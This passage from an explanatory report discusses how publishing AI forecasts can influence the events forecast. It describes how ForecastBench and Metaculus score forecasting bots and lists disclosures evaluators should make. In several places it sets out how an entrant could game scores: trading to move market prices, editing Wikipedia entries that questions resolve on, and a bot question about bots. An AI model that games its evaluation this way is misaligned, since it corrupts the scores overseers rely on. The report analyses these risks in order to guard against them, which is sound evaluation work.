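Publication can influence outcomes even when its average effect on the score is near zero. For example, publishing might improve the score by 0.08 on the delivery questions and worsen it by 0.08 on the refinancing questions, where owners who read a warning put in more money. The average effect would be zero, but publication would have raised the probability of the favoured outcome by about 13 points in the first group and lowered it by as much in the second.

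Separating the two types reveals this, but effects can also cancel within a type. If events with a forecast of 0.8 happen 80 per cent of the time whether or not the forecast is public, publication may have changed nothing, or it may have prevented 20 per cent of the events and caused another 20 per cent. The averages from even a huge randomised test couldn't distinguish these two cases. The evaluator can look for smaller groups in which the effect should run in one direction, such as companies with and without rich owners. Otherwise, the evaluator can report that publication had no average effect, but not that it had no effect at all.

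### How ForecastBench and Metaculus handle influence

ForecastBench, the source of the finding that AI has roughly matched superforecasters, releases forecasts long before many of the events. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, entrants receive the questions at the start of the day on which forecasts are due and have 24 hours to answer. Anyone can download the forecasts a day later, resolution begins after 14 days, and an entry joins the main leaderboard after 50. The scores therefore measure published forecasts, even if few people act on a benchmark entry.

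*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It scored an unresolved market question against the previous day's crowd forecast, then replaced that score once the answer was known. Under this rule, an entrant could improve its provisional score by trading. If it had forecast 0.70 and the price was 0.60, its squared-error penalty would be 0.01, and bets that raised the price to 0.65 would cut the penalty to 0.0025. The random bets on Manifold, one of the benchmark's sources, showed that small trades can affect prices for weeks. ForecastBench favors heavily traded questions, whose prices are harder to move, and the real outcome eventually corrects the score. But some questions stay open for years. One question in 2025, which Bastani and colleagues give as an example, was whether a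 human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

The scoring has since changed. In the August 2026 recalculation, Dominus worked from resolved market questions and subtracted the market's Brier score on the day the forecasts were due. Moving the market price after that day no longer helps an entrant, but moving it on that day still could. A less accurate price makes a question count as harder, which improves the adjusted score of everyone who answered it. This would give an entrant an advantage over entrants from other rounds, including the superforecasters of 2024, but not over rivals in the same round.

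An entrant would gain little by pushing market prices. Moving a well-calibrated price 5 percentage points in either direction worsens its expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 0.0047 on the adjusted market score, so an entrant would have to move the price that far on every question to gain about half of that lead. Neither Dominus nor the benchmark's documentation reports anyone trying this.

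Forecasters can also affect a result without trading. Some ForecastBench questions ask what will be listed on Wikipedia on a certain date, such as who holds a swimming record. Because anyone can edit Wikipedia, an entrant could change the listed holder more easily than the actual record.

Metaculus avoids the price problem by scoring forecasters against one another after the answer is known. In the early 2026 tournament described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, each question was open for an hour and a half, with the bots' forecasts hidden. Only the forecast standing at the close counted. Metaculus also leaves bots out of its aggregates by default, so they can't easily sway the site's human forecasters through its crowd forecast.

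Hiding forecasts until a question closes prevents copying, but publishing them then can still influence the event, which may be weeks or months away. Under the 2024 tournament rules, Metaculus made the bots' reasoning public as soon as each question closed. To measure accuracy without influence, it would have to keep the forecasts and the reasoning hidden until the event was over.

Metaculus also decides how questions resolve. Its general competition rules bar employees from entering and disqualify anyone who enters twice, but Metaculus doesn't mention entrants who influence the events they forecast. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the early 2026 tournament. Its fortnightly MiniBench contests resolve questions automatically, so a forecast can't sway a human judge, though Metaculus (2026) expects the results to be slightly noisier.

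The bots could have influenced the outcome of at least one Metaculus question, which was whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest in early 2025. The professionals gave this a 0.7 per cent chance and the bots 81 per cent, and it happened. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* lists the question among the bots' biggest wins. There is no sign that the bots did anything to bring the result about. Metaculus says they failed to find the current rankings of the site's bots, 277th and 299th, and were optimistic about AI progress. But the outcome depended on how well bots forecast, so an audit should score this question separately from questions about unemployment or the weather.

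Either organisation could run an experiment by keeping a random half of each entry's forecasts secret until the events are over. By the earlier calculation, detecting a difference of 0.02 requires about 3,140 independent questions. ForecastBench has 250 market questions in each two-week round, so one entrant would need about six months of rounds, plus time for the questions to resolve. The result would be most useful for a system whose forecasts people already follow.

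### What to disclose

A score is hard to interpret without its date and the raw figures behind it. Dominus found that a shift in ForecastBench's scale lowered the superforecasters' published index on market questions by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and their accuracy relative to the market hadn't changed. Early rankings can also reverse. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April only one still did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

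An evaluator's report should therefore disclose:

- how many forecasts the evaluator published and sealed, how many leaked, and how many questions in each group had no valid answer
- raw Brier scores for both groups with their dates and intervals, before and after any leak correction
- how often the events happened in each group, by type of event, and when the evaluator chose the types
- who saw each forecast before the outcome and when, including the operator's traders
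- what the operator and its clients stood to gain, and what they could do to affect the result
- who resolved the questions, and whether they had seen the forecasts
- the assumptions behind any bounds, and the range without them
- every test that the evaluator ran, including those that disagreed, and the tests that lack of access ruled out
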